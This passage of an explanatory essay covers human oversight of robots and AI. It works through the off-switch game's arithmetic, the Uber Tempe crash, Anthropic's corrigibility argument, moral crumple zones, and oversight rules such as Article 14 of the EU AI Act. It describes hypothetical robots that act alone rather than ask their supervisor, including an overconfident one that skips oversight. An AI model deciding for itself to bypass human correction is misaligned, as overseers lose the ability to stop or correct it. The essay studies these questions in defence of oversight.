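People make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e. The value of asking is:

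0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

The table compares this with an action that is more likely to be good:

| Choice | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | −2 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 6 − 14e | 9 − 11e |
| Asking is best if | e is below about 0.43 | e is below about 0.18 |

When a robot is unsure whether an action is good, even a supervisor who is wrong four times in ten is worth asking. When the robot is more confident, the supervisor has to be much more reliable, because most of her mistakes will be refusals of good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure of its task and the child is a very poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch.

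Their own model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, instead of using a fixed error rate. With one choice of settings, the supervisor would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12%. Asking would be worth about 3.4 in the doubtful case and 6.3 in the confident one, so the robot would ask in the first and act alone in the second. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

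A complacent supervisor approves everything, so all her errors are approvals of bad actions, a pattern that a single error rate does not show. In the doubtful case, asking her is worth 6 − 8 = −2, the same as acting alone and worse than stopping. She therefore adds nothing, even though she is right 60% of the time, a record that might look acceptable.

The calculation also leaves out several costs:

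- Delay: if waiting for an answer costs 1, then in the confident case asking is best only when e is below about 0.09. In Tempe, the alert came so late that an answer was impossible.
- Fatigue: a supervisor whose error rate rises from 0.1 in the morning to 0.25 by evening is worth asking about the confident case only early in her shift.
- Shared errors: suppose half of the bad outcomes come from something the cameras do not show. A remote supervisor will approve all of those. If she is otherwise wrong 10% of the time, the value of asking in the doubtful case falls from 4.6 to 1.

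The robot may also misjudge the probability that its action is good. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, but the robot estimates it at 0.9, and the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 7 and asking 6.8, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth −2 and asking 3.2. A robot that decides for itself when to ask will fail to ask when it is overconfident. Uber's car is an extreme example, because there was no reason for its software to alert anyone while it predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the way.

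Anthropic, an AI company, uses a similar argument in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude AI models. Training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and nobody can yet verify a model's motives and reasoning well enough to rule this out. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. Claude may still object openly or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. Anthropic accepts that this priority will lead to worse results when the model is right and people are mistaken, and it expects to allow more independence as trust grows. The argument supports leaving people in control of the off switch, but the protection this gives depends on how well they use it.

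### Who takes the blame

When a supervised machine causes harm, the supervisor is the most visible person to hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

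The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No court tried the managers who had removed the second operator, or the engineers who had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

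But the operator was partly responsible for the crash. She could have stopped the car, she knew that watching the road was her job, and she chose to play a television show. Elish's idea is most convincing when an operator does her best with too little time or information, such as a remote assistant working from blurred video. The outcome in Tempe was unfair mainly because nobody else was blamed.

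Murphy and Woods would place the main duty earlier, with whoever puts the robot to work. In 2009 they proposed three alternatives to Asimov's laws:

- People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
- A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly and without breaking the other two laws.

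Their first law would have made Uber's staffing and supervision part of the car's safety case. They suggest that developers ask themselves what a panel of engineers would write about their work after an accident. In Uber's case, the NTSB wrote that the company had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. Under their second law, the bullies who order Asimov's robot Andrew to take himself apart would lack the authority to give that order, because they are passers-by. The Uber car's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a smooth handover of control.

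Murphy and Woods accept that where a reaction has to be very fast, a pilot may be unable to override software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. Their proposal therefore allows built-in constraints, as long as designers decide in advance who is in control and when. A weakness of the proposal is that "highest standards" means little where no standards exist. At the time of the NTSB report, the US government had no safety standards for automated driving, and companies could choose whether to submit an assessment of their own safety.

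A group of British researchers also addressed its rules to people. Two public research councils brought the group together in 2010, and Winfield, who built the robots that predict harm, was a member. His website has an early version of the five rules, *draft ethical principles of robotics*. Under this draft, designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. People, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they must design and operate robots to comply with the law as far as practicable. Robots are products and should be safe and secure. Their makers should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

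A commentary on the second rule in *Principles of Robotics* (2016) observes that few people intend to build a robot that breaks the law. But designers are not lawyers, and they may need reminding that people's rights sometimes matter more than doing a task as well as possible. This is sensible advice for a company that wants its delivery robots to film everyone they pass. The last rule, which calls for naming the person responsible for a robot, would help an injured person find someone to sue. But if a company named a poorly paid operator, the rule could create a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The rule therefore works best when the person named has the power to change the robot.

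### Laws that require oversight

Many governments legally require human oversight of computer systems that help officials make decisions. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some require that officials be free to overrule the computer, and some require a person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

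Green argues that human oversight policies can do harm. They give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and they shift the blame for the system's mistakes to front-line staff. The same worry applies to the human judgement that US policy requires over autonomous weapons. Green would instead have an agency justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review.

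Green's findings may not carry over directly to test drivers. His evidence concerns decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where an official has time to think but may not learn for months whether she was right. A test driver has only seconds but can see an error as it happens. Green's remedy does carry over, and the NTSB recommended something close to it for Arizona. Companies would have to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and experts would evaluate it before the state granted a permit.

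Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts much of the duty on the companies that develop AI systems, which must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely, for example with a stop button. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

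Article 14 is better than simply requiring a human in the loop because it covers the design of the system as well as the person. An alert that arrives 0.2 seconds before a crash would not meet its standard, although the Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws. But knowing about overreliance does not stop it. Uber's operators learned about their system's limits in training, and supervisors still caught 18 of them breaking the rule on phones. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties in Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.
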